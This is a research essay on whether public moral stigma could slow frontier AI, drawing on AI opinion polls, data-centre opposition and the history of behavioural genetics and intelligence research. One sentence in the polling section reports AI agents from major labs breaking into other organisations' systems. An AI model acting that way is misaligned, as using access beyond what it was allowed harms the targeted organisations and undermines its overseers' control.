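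The researchers predicted each application's average rating using a model fitted to the other 99. The model explained 91.4 per cent of the variation between applications when it used all five qualities, and 69.6 per cent when it used only risk and benefit. So people seem to care about honesty, naturalness and accountability as well as risks and benefits. But the first figure overstates how well the five qualities explain people's judgements, because averages hide disagreements between individuals, and people may call an application dishonest because they have already decided they dislike it. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this by giving equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted an application and people who rejected it, the model explained 46.6 per cent.

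Some of the ratings relate to triggers that Miller predicted. Nearly everyone who judged a romantic relationship with an AI robot called it unnatural, and nearly everyone called it risky to let AI make decisions about launching conventional weapons. The evidence is weaker for Miller's idea that people might come to see AI systems as slaves. Participants on the whole found it acceptable for an organisation to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing (5.24), and only slightly unacceptable to treat an AI with human-like intelligence as property (3.65).

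In January 2026, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch) tested whether a moral objection to one use of AI carries over to related uses. The study surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses. These ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country. The study measured principled opposition by asking whether people agreed with certain statements, for example that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

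People who agreed were less willing to accept the autonomous system. But they supported the six uses taken together about as much as everyone else did, so the objection hardly extended beyond killing without human control. Even for the autonomous system, the belief that AI benefits society predicted people's answers about four times as strongly as principled opposition did.

People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more willing to let the military use it. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people may want their own side to have a dangerous technology that rivals are developing, though the survey cannot confirm this. If they are right, fear of AI could sometimes increase demand for it.

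The single attitude in the American study is compatible with the narrow objection in the military one. One person might condemn both AI art and AI lawyers because she dislikes AI in general, while another might object to autonomous killing for a reason that has nothing to do with satellite images. The general dislike matters more for frontier progress, but all these researchers asked about uses of AI, not about training better models.

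### What moral objectors do

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also tested whether people would act on their views at some cost to themselves. They invited earlier participants back after 75 or 573 days and gave them a grading task in which it would pay to use AI. Participants whose earlier moralisation score was one standard deviation higher used AI 42 per cent less. (If scores follow the usual bell curve, about one person in six is at least that far above the average.)

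This is good evidence that the survey answers reflected real attitudes, because the participants gave up a benefit, some of them more than a year and a half after they answered. It does not prove that they did so for moral reasons, since people who had found AI unreliable, or had little practice with it, might also have scored high and used it less. Turning down help with a task is also a private choice, whereas Miller's argument depends on people penalising others, by ending a friendship or refusing a contract.

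The researchers also measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained about as much of it as those about GM food and vaccines. Its use surged after companies launched popular products such as the image generator DALL-E, most sharply in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. So public argument about AI became more moralised without the kind of scandal Miller described. However, editors choose headlines to attract readers, so headlines are only an indirect guide to what readers believe.

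### What the polls asked

Ordinary polls find much wider discontent. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 that did not all ask the same question. Depending on the poll, between 55 and 77 per cent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster and dates | What people answered | Result |
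|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI in the US is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Whether companies should stop or slow "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or speed up | 47% slow down, 30% stop |
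| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 43% slow down, 12% stop |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence is moving too quickly", too slowly or about right | 59% too quickly |

Fox News asked about the use of AI, not its development. Only Quinnipiac and CBS News asked what AI companies should do. Quinnipiac offered a halt until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and 30 per cent chose it. CBS News offered a halt without that condition, and 12 per cent chose it. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap, but many people would apparently support a halt only as a safety measure.

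None of the five questions mentions right or wrong. Someone who thinks frontier training is simply immoral would presumably want it to stop, so the 12 per cent is probably a better guide to the number of moral opponents than the 77 per cent. It is still a rough guide, because a person can want AI development to stop only out of fear.

Other pollsters have found less discontent. In a poll for Politico in May, 44 per cent of respondents said AI was developing too quickly (Alberto 2026, *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*).

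The autumn polls followed several incidents in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. These look like warning shots, but they seem to have had little effect on the share of people who think AI is moving too fast. YouGov (2026) had already put that share at 71 per cent of Americans in May, and it found the same percentage among registered voters in October.

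Democrats and Republicans moved apart on AI. Around the start of June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. By October the figures were 82 and 59 per cent, though the October poll covered only registered voters. If opinion on AI becomes a matter of party loyalty, a majority of the public could still hold this view, but a law based on it would be less likely to win support from both parties.

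AP-NORC also asked what the government should do about AI. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation. Many people evidently want both restrictions on AI and further progress in it.

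### Opposition to data centres

Americans object most to AI when it takes the form of a data centre near them. In March 2026, 71 per cent said they would oppose an AI data centre in their area, including 48 per cent who would strongly oppose it, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never gone above 63 per cent since Gallup first asked in 2001.

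In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centres to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and 16 per cent mentioned pollution. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons concerned AI itself. On this evidence, opposition to data centres involves fairly little moral stigma, and a developer could answer much of it by using less water and paying for its own power supply.

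However, people may have reasons they don't state. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who moralised AI typically justified their opposition in practical terms. Gallup's figures are consistent with this, since 52 per cent of people who were not worried about the environment still opposed a local data centre. But if people who give practical reasons could always have unstated moral ones, no answer to Gallup's question could count against the theory. A more informative test would be to offer opponents a guarantee on their bills and water supply, and see how many changed their minds.

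Opinion on data centres has also changed quickly. In March 2025, 51 per cent of voters supported local construction and 26 per cent opposed it, according to a Change Research poll that Alberto cites. By April 2026, about 26 per cent supported it and 65 per cent opposed it. Although people can form moral convictions quickly, a view that reversed in about a year might reverse again.

### Priorities and use

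The economy, not AI, was the top issue for voters in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to an exit poll that asked them to choose their most important issue from a list (CBS News, 2026). The state of democracy came second overall, though Republican voters put immigration second. The question recorded only each voter's first choice, so it would miss people for whom AI came third. AI may also influence votes indirectly. Alberto suggested in May that it might be a cause of economic anxiety, at a time when the cost of living dominated voters' concerns.

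Americans are using AI more while they grow more hostile to it. In February 2026, 49 per cent of adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 24 per cent used them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In the same survey, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly. Forty per cent expected it to harm society over the next 20 years, and 16 per cent expected it to do good. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 per cent between April and November 2025.

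Growing familiarity with AI may not reduce hostility to it. Use and hostility have risen together over time, and in a survey of people aged 14 to 29 that Alberto cites, excitement about AI fell by 18 percentage points in a year even among those who used it daily. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it (a correlation of 0.22), but that could be because people who like AI choose to use it.

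People can consistently use AI and want it to slow down, just as a driver can support a lower speed limit while still driving at the current one. Some people also use chatbots because their employers expect it. Widespread use is still a problem for Miller's argument, because it is hard for people to shun someone for building a tool they use, and users' payments help fund the next training run.

### A committed minority or a broad majority

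People unhappy with AI seem to include a broad majority who want it to slow down but mostly vote on other issues, and a smaller group who condemn it outright. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Inzlicht insists that people who moralise AI are a minority, however loud.

In politics, a committed minority often achieves more than a lukewarm majority. For years, more than eight in ten Americans have told pollsters they favour background checks on all gun sales, but Congress has never required them, partly because opponents care more and vote accordingly. The Anti-Saloon League helped win a national ban on alcohol in 1919 by directing a bloc of voters, large enough to decide close races, to whichever candidate supported the ban. The ban lasted less than fourteen years, so a determined minority can also win a law that the public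 will not keep.

Unlike the gun lobby, opponents of AI have a public that mostly leans towards their side, so a politician who supports them risks little with other voters. But AI companies and their investors are a committed minority on the other side, with far more at stake than the average voter and a great deal of money to spend on politics. The majority's mild dislike of AI may therefore have more influence on a county board, where a few dozen angry residents can fill the room, than in Congress.

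AI researchers' colleagues are much more optimistic about the technology than the public is. In a 2025 Pew report, 56 per cent of the AI experts surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public.

The next generation of recruits may hear more disapproval from their friends. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 48 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Alberto reports that students have booed graduation speakers who talked about AI, though apparently not at science and engineering schools, where frontier developers are likely to find many of their staff.

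## Case histories of behavioural genetics and intelligence research

Miller drew his evidence that condemnation slows research from fields close to his own. He claimed in 2023 that left-wing critics had been "extremely successful" in slowing behavioural genetics and intelligence research, along with evolutionary psychology and the study of sex differences. By his account, they deterred students, cut off government funding, shut researchers out of leading journals and limited the fields' influence on policy. He thought opponents of AI could use the same methods.

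The history of behavioural genetics and intelligence research only partly supports his view. Critics stopped particular projects, and the findings have had little influence on policy, but the science still grew quickly.

### What the fields study, and why many people distrust them

Behavioural geneticists study how far genetic differences between people account for differences in their behaviour, abilities and mental health. Intelligence researchers study what tests of reasoning, memory and vocabulary measure, and how the scores relate to schooling, work and health. The fields overlap heavily because behavioural geneticists have studied intelligence since the 1920s.

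Their classic method uses twins. Identical twins have the same DNA, while fraternal twins are no more alike genetically than other siblings. If both kinds of twins share their surroundings to the same degree, the extra resemblance between identical twins must come from their genes. Researchers then estimate heritability (h²), the share of the variation in a population that goes with genetic differences, by doubling the gap between the two correlations (r):

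h² = 2 × (r identical − r fraternal)

In *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* (2023), the behavioural geneticist Robert Plomin cites a 1963 review of 52 family, twin and adoption studies. In that review, the IQs of identical twins correlated at 0.87 and those of fraternal twins at 0.53, which implies a heritability of 68 per cent.

People often misread heritability figures. Height is highly heritable, but people in many countries are much taller than their great-grandparents because they eat better. Heritability within a group also cannot explain why two groups differ on average.

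Behavioural genetics and intelligence research got their bad name from eugenics, the movement to improve the human race by controlling who has children. *The XYY Controversy* (Pritchard and Goldfarb, 2000) describes how support from geneticists and the educated public led governments to sterilise large numbers of people they considered inferior. The Nazis took eugenics much further, and the reaction to their crimes temporarily halted applied human genetics.

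Plomin tells a similar story about the study of behaviour. Researchers published the first twin and adoption studies of IQ in the 1920s, but the rise of Nazi eugenics "squelched" the work, and only a few studies appeared in the next two decades. Fuller and Thompson considered leaving research on humans out of the field's first textbook, published in 1960. Even the 1963 review in *Science* had only 22 citations in its first five years.

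These three decades of scarce research on humans may be the field's largest slowdown, and they came before the campaigns of the 1970s. It is hard to say how much of the slowdown moral revulsion caused. Behaviourism, which explains behaviour by learning, had been gaining ground in American psychology since the 1910s and would have drawn students away from genetics anyway. If revulsion was the main cause, it took atrocities on a scale no AI scandal has approached.

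### Arthur Jensen's article

In 1969 Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, published *How Much Can We Boost IQ and Scholastic Achievement?* He argued that programmes to raise poor children's IQs had largely failed and that differences in IQ between individuals were mostly genetic. He also suggested that genes might partly explain the gap in average scores between black and white Americans. Students demonstrated against him, and for a time he needed police protection on campus.

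The psychologist Leon Kamin wrote the best-known reply, *The Science and Politics of I.Q.* (1974). He concluded that there were no data that should persuade a prudent person that IQ was at all heritable, and he accused the researchers of believing that people at the bottom of society were genetically inferior. Plomin thinks the book increased hostility to the whole field.

But some of Kamin's criticism was scientific, and some of it was right. He noticed that Cyril Burt, a famous British psychologist, had reported the same correlation for separated twins, to three decimal places, as his sample grew. That is nearly impossible with real data, and researchers stopped relying on Burt. Kamin's overall conclusion has not lasted, since much larger studies kept finding substantial heritability.

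The hostility does not seem to have driven people out of the field. Behavioural geneticists founded a professional association and a journal in 1970, a year after Jensen's article. According to Plomin, research then grew exponentially "despite this hostility", and twin and adoption researchers made most of their major discoveries in the 1970s and 1980s. Jensen stayed at Berkeley until he retired. His article had 900 citations in five years, many from people attacking it, so the controversy gave the subject a wider audience than the quietly received review of 1963 had.

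Plomin was celebrating his own field, and he may make its recovery look smoother than it was. Research on Jensen's most inflammatory question, whether genes explain differences in average IQ between races, also recovered much less than the rest of the field. Mainstream geneticists still reject work claiming that they do. They have scientific reasons, because ancestry is hard to separate from the effects of poverty and discrimination, so it is hard to tell how much of their avoidance comes from stigma.

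### The Boston newborn study

Most men have one X and one Y chromosome, but about one in 1,000 has an extra Y. In the 1960s researchers found eight such men among 197 patients at a Scottish hospital for people with dangerous behaviour, more than 30 times the expected number. Newspapers began writing about a "criminal chromosome". Many readers believed a false report that the murderer of eight student nurses in Chicago had an extra Y.

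By the end of the decade Stanley Walzer, a child psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, and the geneticist Park Gerald were testing newborn boys at the Boston Hospital for Women. They planned to follow the development of those with an extra X or Y chromosome. The Justice Department and a federal centre for the study of crime gave them more than $465,000 over eight years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ending the Test for Extra Chromosomes*.

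The microbiologist Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard and the biologist Jonathan King of MIT led a campaign by Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, to stop the study. In *Actions on XYY Research* (1975), the group argued that there was little or no evidence that an extra Y chromosome caused antisocial behaviour, and that parents who expected their son to be violent might help to make him so. It also objected that the researchers had not obtained proper consent, and that such studies led people to blame social unrest on genes instead of injustice.

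The objection about consent was serious. At first the hospital told mothers about the test only through a line in its brochure. When a boy tested positive, an investigator asked his worried parents to join the study. Walzer later began asking for written consent before the blood test, but he still had to either tell parents what he was looking for, which might frighten them about an unproven danger, or deceive them by keeping quiet.

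*The XYY Controversy (Continued)* (1975), the critics' account, describes repeated defeats. They complained to Harvard in May 1974, got a hearing in October and took the story to the press in November. Two committees then approved the study. On 14 March 1975 the medical faculty voted 199 to 35 against reopening the review. The critics wrote that the faculty refused a secret ballot and that junior staff were afraid to vote with them, so the vote may overstate support for the study.

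Seven weeks later, Walzer stopped testing newborns. He told the Crimson that his critics had not forced him to stop and that it suited him to concentrate on the more than 80 boys already in his study. But by then he had received threatening phone calls, and two children's rights groups had threatened to sue him over consent. The director of one group told the Crimson that the legal issue was the narrowest, but also "the best handle". Later that year another Harvard professor, Bernard Davis, blamed "adverse pressure and publicity" for the end of the screening, as The Harvard Crimson (1975) reported.

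So a small group of scientists with almost no faculty support ended a funded project that two committees had approved. The effect spread beyond Boston. Science for the People reported that screening newborns for the extra Y chromosome had stopped across the United States, and Pritchard and Goldfarb agree that other researchers also gave it up.

The campaign did not stop scientists from answering the main question. Herman Witkin and colleagues used Danish records to find 12 men with an extra Y among more than 4,000 tall men, and published their results in 1976. *Neurocognitive outcomes of individuals with a sex chromosome trisomy* reports that 41.7 per cent of the 12 (five men) had criminal convictions, compared with 9.3 per cent of the men without an extra chromosome. Most of the crimes involved no aggression, and the lower average intelligence of the men with an extra Y explained part of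 the difference. The critics were right that the "criminal chromosome" was a myth, although the link with convictions was real.

Researchers probably learned less about how such boys grow up. Only one boy in 1,000 is affected, so a researcher has to screen thousands of newborns to find a handful, and American hospitals had stopped screening. Scottish researchers did identify a group at birth and follow them into adulthood. But *Early manifestations in a cohort of children prenatally diagnosed with 47,XYY* still describes controlled studies as scarce, even though prenatal tests now reveal many more cases.

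### The conference on genetics and crime

In 1992 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, promised the University of Maryland $78,000 for a conference called "Genetic Factors in Crime". The subject was especially sensitive that year. Time's *Seeking The Roots of Violence* recounts that Frederick Goodwin, a senior federal health official, had recently lost his post amid outrage after he mentioned inner cities and "jungles" while discussing violence among monkeys.

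The NAACP, a leading civil rights organisation, and the Congressional Black Caucus objected to the conference. In July NIH froze its funding. An official said the brochure named NIH as a co-sponsor, which might suggest that the agency endorsed a link between genes and crime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funding Cutoff Ends Meeting on Genetics, Crime*. The university accused NIH of attacking academic freedom and postponed the conference indefinitely.

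The legal scholar David Wasserman, who organised the meeting, had never meant to promote the idea. According to his grant abstract, reproduced on Grantome, the meeting would bring geneticists together with historians, philosophers and lawyers to examine the problems that such research raised. The campaign therefore took funding from a meeting where critics of the research would have featured prominently.

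Wasserman tried again in September 1995 with a milder title, "The Meaning and Significance of Research on Genetics and Criminal Behavior", and invited more critics. On the second day, protesters entered the meeting rooms and challenged the speakers. The campaign had delayed the conference by three years, but it took place and led to a book.

Criminologists' avoidance of the subject lasted much longer. Deseret News' *New look at genetic basis for crime* quotes the psychologist Terrie Moffitt as saying in 2011 that for 30 or 40 years most criminologists "couldn't say the word 'genetics' without spitting". If she was right, this was a chilling effect on a whole discipline, but the 1992 campaign can't have caused something that began decades earlier. The avoidance also didn't stop psychologists from studying the subject. In 2002 Moffitt, Avshalom Caspi and others published a famous study of a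 gene and violent behaviour in maltreated boys, using men born in Dunedin, New Zealand.

In Undark's *Reflecting on the 'Crime Gene' Conference, 30 Years Later* (2025), the evolutionary biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu blames the organisers more than the protesters for the damage. He writes that the organisers' bombastic framing in 1992 may have harmed genetic research on behaviour, even for scientists who don't want to predict behaviour.

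### Limits on NIH data

Geneticists today depend more on data than on conferences. NIH runs the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which combines genome scans of several million people with records of their health, education and income. In October 2022 James Lee, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reported that NIH was restricting use of the database for research on intelligence.

Lee wrote in City Journal's *Don't Even Go There* that NIH had sometimes refused data to him and colleagues at other universities when they applied to study how intelligence, education and health are related. The stated reason was that studying the genetics of those traits was "stigmatizing". In some cases NIH withdrew permission it had already given. Lee added that none of the projects concerned differences between races or sexes, and that he could find no legal basis for the restrictions. The psychologist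 Stuart Ritchie supported him by quoting rules against using another set of genetic data to study intelligence, education or income.

If Lee is right, officials had extended their caution from research on race to research on intelligence in general. Miller's theory predicts this, since he expects stigma to spread by association. But Lee gave no count of refusals, so we cannot tell how much research the policy stopped.

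According to McIntire (2026), in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*, NIH discourages research that could promote negative stereotypes or cause social harm, partly because of the history of eugenics. People who gave their DNA for medical research might also object to other uses, and several families told McIntire they would never have taken part if they had known how some researchers would use their children's data.

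McIntire's main case is Bryan Pesta, a management professor at Cleveland State University. In 2018 Pesta told NIH that he wanted to compare the brains and cognitive abilities of men and women. A collaborator had advised him in an email that this would be "a sneaky way" to get data for research on race. In 2019, he and three others published a paper claiming that people of mixed race with more European ancestry were more intelligent, probably for genetic reasons. NIH ordered him to stop work on the data. About a year later, while still investigating him, it gave him data from a second study, which covered more than 11,000 children. It suspended his access in 2021, and his university fired him in 2022, but his collaborators went on publishing. The group has produced at least 16 papers on race and intelligence from the second study's data.

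The restrictions may therefore have been hardest on researchers who described their plans honestly. They also depended on who governed. Within weeks of President Trump's return to office in 2025, NIH revised its guidelines for a large genetic database and removed mentions of skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from the description of stigmatising research.

### How fast the science grew

All four episodes concern particular people and projects, but the field as a whole grew. *Publication Trends Over 55 Years of Behavioral Genetic Research* (Ayorech, Selzam and colleagues, 2016) searched a large database of psychology journals and found 46,941 papers on the genetics of behaviour published from 1960 to 2014. Growth was slow in the 1960s and 1970s. From 1995 onwards the number of papers almost doubled every five years, and nearly 20,000 appeared in the last five years of that period. Scientific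 publishing overall takes roughly 15 to 20 years to double.

The count is rough. When the researchers checked their search results, they found that about a quarter of the papers were in the wrong category or should have been excluded. Many of the rest concern animals, but human studies grew just as clearly. Papers that examined human DNA directly rose from 2,034 in 2000–2004 to 9,406 in 2010–2014. Twin research also continued on a large scale. A 2015 analysis by Tinca Polderman and colleagues covered 2,748 publications and more than 14 million twin pairs, as *Missing compared to what?* reports, although that total counts many twins more than once.

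"Behaviour" in these figures includes depression, addiction and schizophrenia, which carry much less stigma than intelligence. The genetics of education is a better test, because researchers often use years of schooling as a stand-in for intelligence. In a genome-wide association study, they search hundreds of thousands or millions of places in many people's DNA for variants that are slightly more common among those with more schooling. They can then combine the small effects into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from a person's DNA.

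| Study | People | Variants found | Variation in schooling that a score predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rietveld and colleagues, 2013 | about 100,000 | 3 | about 2% |
| Lee and colleagues, 2018 | 1.1 million | 1,271 | 11–13% |
| Okbay and colleagues, 2022 | 3 million | nearly 4,000 | 12–16% |

The number of people studied grew 30-fold in nine years, or about 1.46-fold a year. James Lee, who led the 2018 study of a million people, complained about NIH four years later. The field has clearly not stopped if one of the main victims of a restriction has also led a study of that size.

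Weak methods probably held the field back more than its opponents did. In the 1990s researchers could afford to test only a few genes at a time, so they picked genes that seemed likely to matter. They published thousands of positive results, most of which turned out to be false. One team used three large samples to test 12 genes that others had linked to intelligence, and none of the links held up. The effects of single variants are so small that finding them requires enormous samples. Progress came when companies began to sell cheap chips that read hundreds of thousands of variants at once.

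Those chips were products of medical genetics, which the public supports. This may be the main reason stigma failed to slow the field. Opponents could attack the study of intelligence, but the equipment and most of the DNA samples existed because people wanted to understand diseases. Frontier AI also shares its computer chips with other industries, but it needs so many that opponents could restrict the largest data centres without affecting most other uses.

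Stigma may have slowed the field despite its rapid growth. In 2018 the largest study of intelligence itself covered about 270,000 people, a quarter as many as the study of schooling published that year. Stigma might explain part of the gap, but a medical researcher can ask about schooling in one question, whereas an intelligence test takes time and money.

The formula for a single lost input gives a rough idea of how long the NIH limits could have delayed research. If the sample grows 1.46-fold a year and the limits made a tenth of the usable data unavailable, researchers reach each sample size a little over three months late. If the limits made half of it unavailable, the delay is about 22 months. The true share is unknown, and the later studies gained little accuracy from their extra participants, so the delay in what researchers learned was probably shorter. Counts of participants and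 papers also leave out the studies that researchers never proposed, which is one reason psychologists have surveyed scientists about self-censorship.

### How controversy changed the field

The sociologist Aaron Panofsky gives a different account of the effects of stigma in *Misbehaving Science* (2014), which traces the history of behavioural genetics through its main controversies. He argues that they changed how the researchers worked and treated one another. Accusations of racism ruined reputations and threatened researchers' access to resources, according to a summary by the UCLA Institute for Society and Genetics (2014), but the field survived and its members adapted.

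In his account, behavioural geneticists under constant attack found it hard to tell constructive criticism from attempts to destroy them. They became less willing to criticise each other, and began to put loyalty to the field and to scientific freedom ahead of social responsibility. The field ended up with low status and limited funding, and researchers gained recognition mainly through publicity, according to a review of the book in New Scientist (2014). The prospect of notoriety even attracted new talent.

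This contradicts Miller on recruitment. Stigma deters people who want a quiet career, but it can attract people who enjoy controversy, leaving the field with fewer members who worry about what outsiders think. Similarly, if the AI developers who care most about public opinion resigned, those who remained might take critics' warnings less seriously and work no more slowly.

The limited funding supports Miller's argument, though Panofsky's history has no comparison field to show how much money behavioural genetics would otherwise have received. The publication counts also complicate the picture of a weak discipline. The journal *Behavior Genetics* carried 12 per cent of the papers that Ayorech and colleagues found from the 1970s and 1980s, but only 1 per cent of those from 2010–2014. The rest appeared in journals of psychology, psychiatry and other subjects, including economics and political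 science. Economists led much of the work on schooling. The specialists may have stayed poorly funded and isolated while researchers in other fields took up their methods.

### Influence on policy

Miller's claim is strongest on policy. Jensen wanted schools to accept that they could do little to raise IQ, but the United States kept Head Start, its largest programme for poor preschoolers, and later expanded it. More recently, some researchers have proposed "precision education", in which schools would fit teaching to a child's genetic profile. Bioethicists in The Hastings Center's *Ethics and the Genomics* warn that this could stigmatise children and make low expectations come true. The proposal has so far had little visible effect on schools.

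Stigma is one explanation. A politician who cited the genetics of intelligence in a debate about schools would invite accusations of racism and gain very little. But the findings also offer little to act on. A teacher who knows that reading ability is partly heritable still doesn't know how to help a child who cannot read, and a score that predicts 12 to 16 per cent of the variation in schooling is a poor predictor of any one pupil's schooling. Schools might therefore have ignored these scores even without the stigma.

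If AI followed the same course, the public might keep it out of schools and courts while laboratories went on training better models.

### Private data and embryo screening

Some of the work also moved out of reach of public funders. About three-quarters of the 3 million people in the 2022 study were customers of 23andMe, a company that sells DNA tests to the public. Researchers turned to the company partly because of NIH and partly because it had data on more people than any public database. Using a private supplier of data made it much harder for any one agency to block the research.

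Companies have also started to sell predictions based on this research. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos, and a laboratory can test a few cells from each. Several American firms were already calculating polygenic scores for the risk of disease. They refused to do so for intelligence or height, although their technology could easily have been extended to both, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. In June 2025 Nucleus Genomics, a start-up in New York, began offering predictions of IQ and other traits, and a competitor, Herasight, followed within weeks.

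The firms' earlier refusal may be the clearest example in this history of stigma delaying something. The first children chosen with such scores are now more than five years old, so the best-known firms held back for roughly that long. Weak predictions probably contributed too, because they gave parents less reason to pay. The restraint ended as soon as one company began offering the predictions.

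In September 2026 Nucleus announced a new model. It put the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos at 14.3 IQ points, as Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports. The gain for parents is half of that, because without the test they would get an average embryo, not the worst one. It depends on three quantities:

expected gain = e(n) × √R² × σ

e(n) is how far the best of n embryos lies above the average, in standard deviations (1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten). R² is the share of the variation between siblings that the score predicts, which Nucleus puts at 0.19. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings, about 10.6 points compared with 15 in the whole population. For ten embryos the gain is 1.54 × 0.436 × 10.6, or about 7 points, and for five it is about 5. In 2019 researchers estimated a gain of only 2.5 points for five embryos,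 which implies a score that predicted about 4 per cent of the variation. On the company's figures, that share has more than quadrupled in seven years.

There are good reasons to doubt that parents will get this much. The advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ, and the company said it would appeal. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that scores can also reflect social advantages that run in families along with genes, and that they work badly for people whose ancestors came from outside Europe. Nucleus tested its model on siblings, who mostly share those advantages, but all of them had European ancestry.

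The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for fertility doctors, concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening of embryos. Some offer it anyway. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, a doctor in Beverly Hills said that most patients who learn about the test want it. One of the clinic's patients had paid about $10,000. None of these firms edits embryos' DNA, which many countries prohibit. They therefore need only the list of genetic variants and some computing, and academics publish much of that list.

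The work did not simply move to China, as people often predict when Americans restrict a technology. *Super babies?*, from the Chinese outlet City News Service, describes the customers for embryo screening as mostly rich families in Silicon Valley. In about 2012 the Chinese genomics company BGI did begin a well-known study of the DNA of some 2,000 people with very high IQs, many of them Americans. The sample was far too small to find variants with such tiny effects, and BGI has apparently published no major result from the study.

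## Surveys of scientists who work under stigma, and what AI researchers have done so far

A few social scientists have asked researchers how they respond to hostility towards their work. These surveys are the best available guide to how AI researchers might react if the public came to despise AI research.

### Grants that Congress attacked

In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) studied American scientists whose research had come under political attack. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. That autumn a congressional employee accidentally sent NIH a list of more than 250 other grants, most of them for research on sex and drug use. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. NIH reviewed every grant,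 defended them all and withdrew no money.

Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers and then sent a survey to all 162. Eighty-two of them (51 per cent) answered.

| What researchers said they did because of the controversy | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed words such as "gay" or "sex workers" from later grant applications | 51% |
| Dropped a study or chose not to renew it | 17% |
| Changed a study to make it less sensitive | 7% |
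| Made a major career change | 5% (four people) |

Of the four who changed careers, two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one continued the work in another country, and only one left academic research altogether.

The most common response was to do the same research under another name. One scientist told Kempner, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". All but eight of the scientists had already applied to NIH for another grant. Almost half felt some pride at being on the list, though most of them also felt anxious or angry.

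Still, about one researcher in six gave up a study after an attack in which nobody lost funding. A campaign that took away grants might have had a larger effect. The amount of science lost is harder to estimate, because a researcher who drops one study usually starts another.

### What psychology professors believe and what they will say

Miller co-wrote a more recent survey, *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024). The team first interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions were taboo in their field, then wrote ten statements based on the interviews, including one that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution. In late 2021 the team invited 4,603 psychology professors at 133 leading American universities to take the survey, and 470 answered at least some of the questions.

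Professors rated each statement from 0 to 100 in three ways: how confident they were that it was true, how reluctant they would be to share their view at work, and how strongly they thought scholars should be discouraged from testing it. Average reluctance ranged from 26 to 50 across the statements. For nine of the ten, professors who believed the statement were more reluctant to share their view than those who did not (correlations of 0.15 to 0.50). The exception was the statement that universities discriminate against Black people, for which doubters were more reluctant. Anyone judging only by psychologists' public statements would therefore underestimate how many of them hold taboo views.

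Professors also feared more punishment than their colleagues said they supported. On average, they put their risk of being ostracised if they shared their views at 55 out of 100, and their risk of being attacked on social media at 64. But when Clark and colleagues asked about a scholar who offered a genetic or evolutionary explanation for racial or gender gaps, average support was only 15 for ostracism and 11 for shaming on social media. Professors may misjudge one another, or a few active critics may be enough to frighten everyone else, as Grace's account of public taboos would predict.

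Some respondents may also have hidden how punitive they are. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark et al., 2023) cites surveys in which 9 to 25 per cent of academics supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings. Among PhD students, 43 per cent did, so the pressure on such scholars may grow as these students replace older staff.

Tenured professors, who are very hard to dismiss, self-censored about as much as untenured professors, scoring 40.0 on an overall measure compared with 40.6. This supports Miller's view that stigma can affect people whose income is safe. However, Clark and colleagues measured reluctance to speak, not whether anyone had abandoned a line of research. This difference is crucial for frontier AI, because an engineer who is too embarrassed to talk about her job can still keep training models.

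### People the surveys miss

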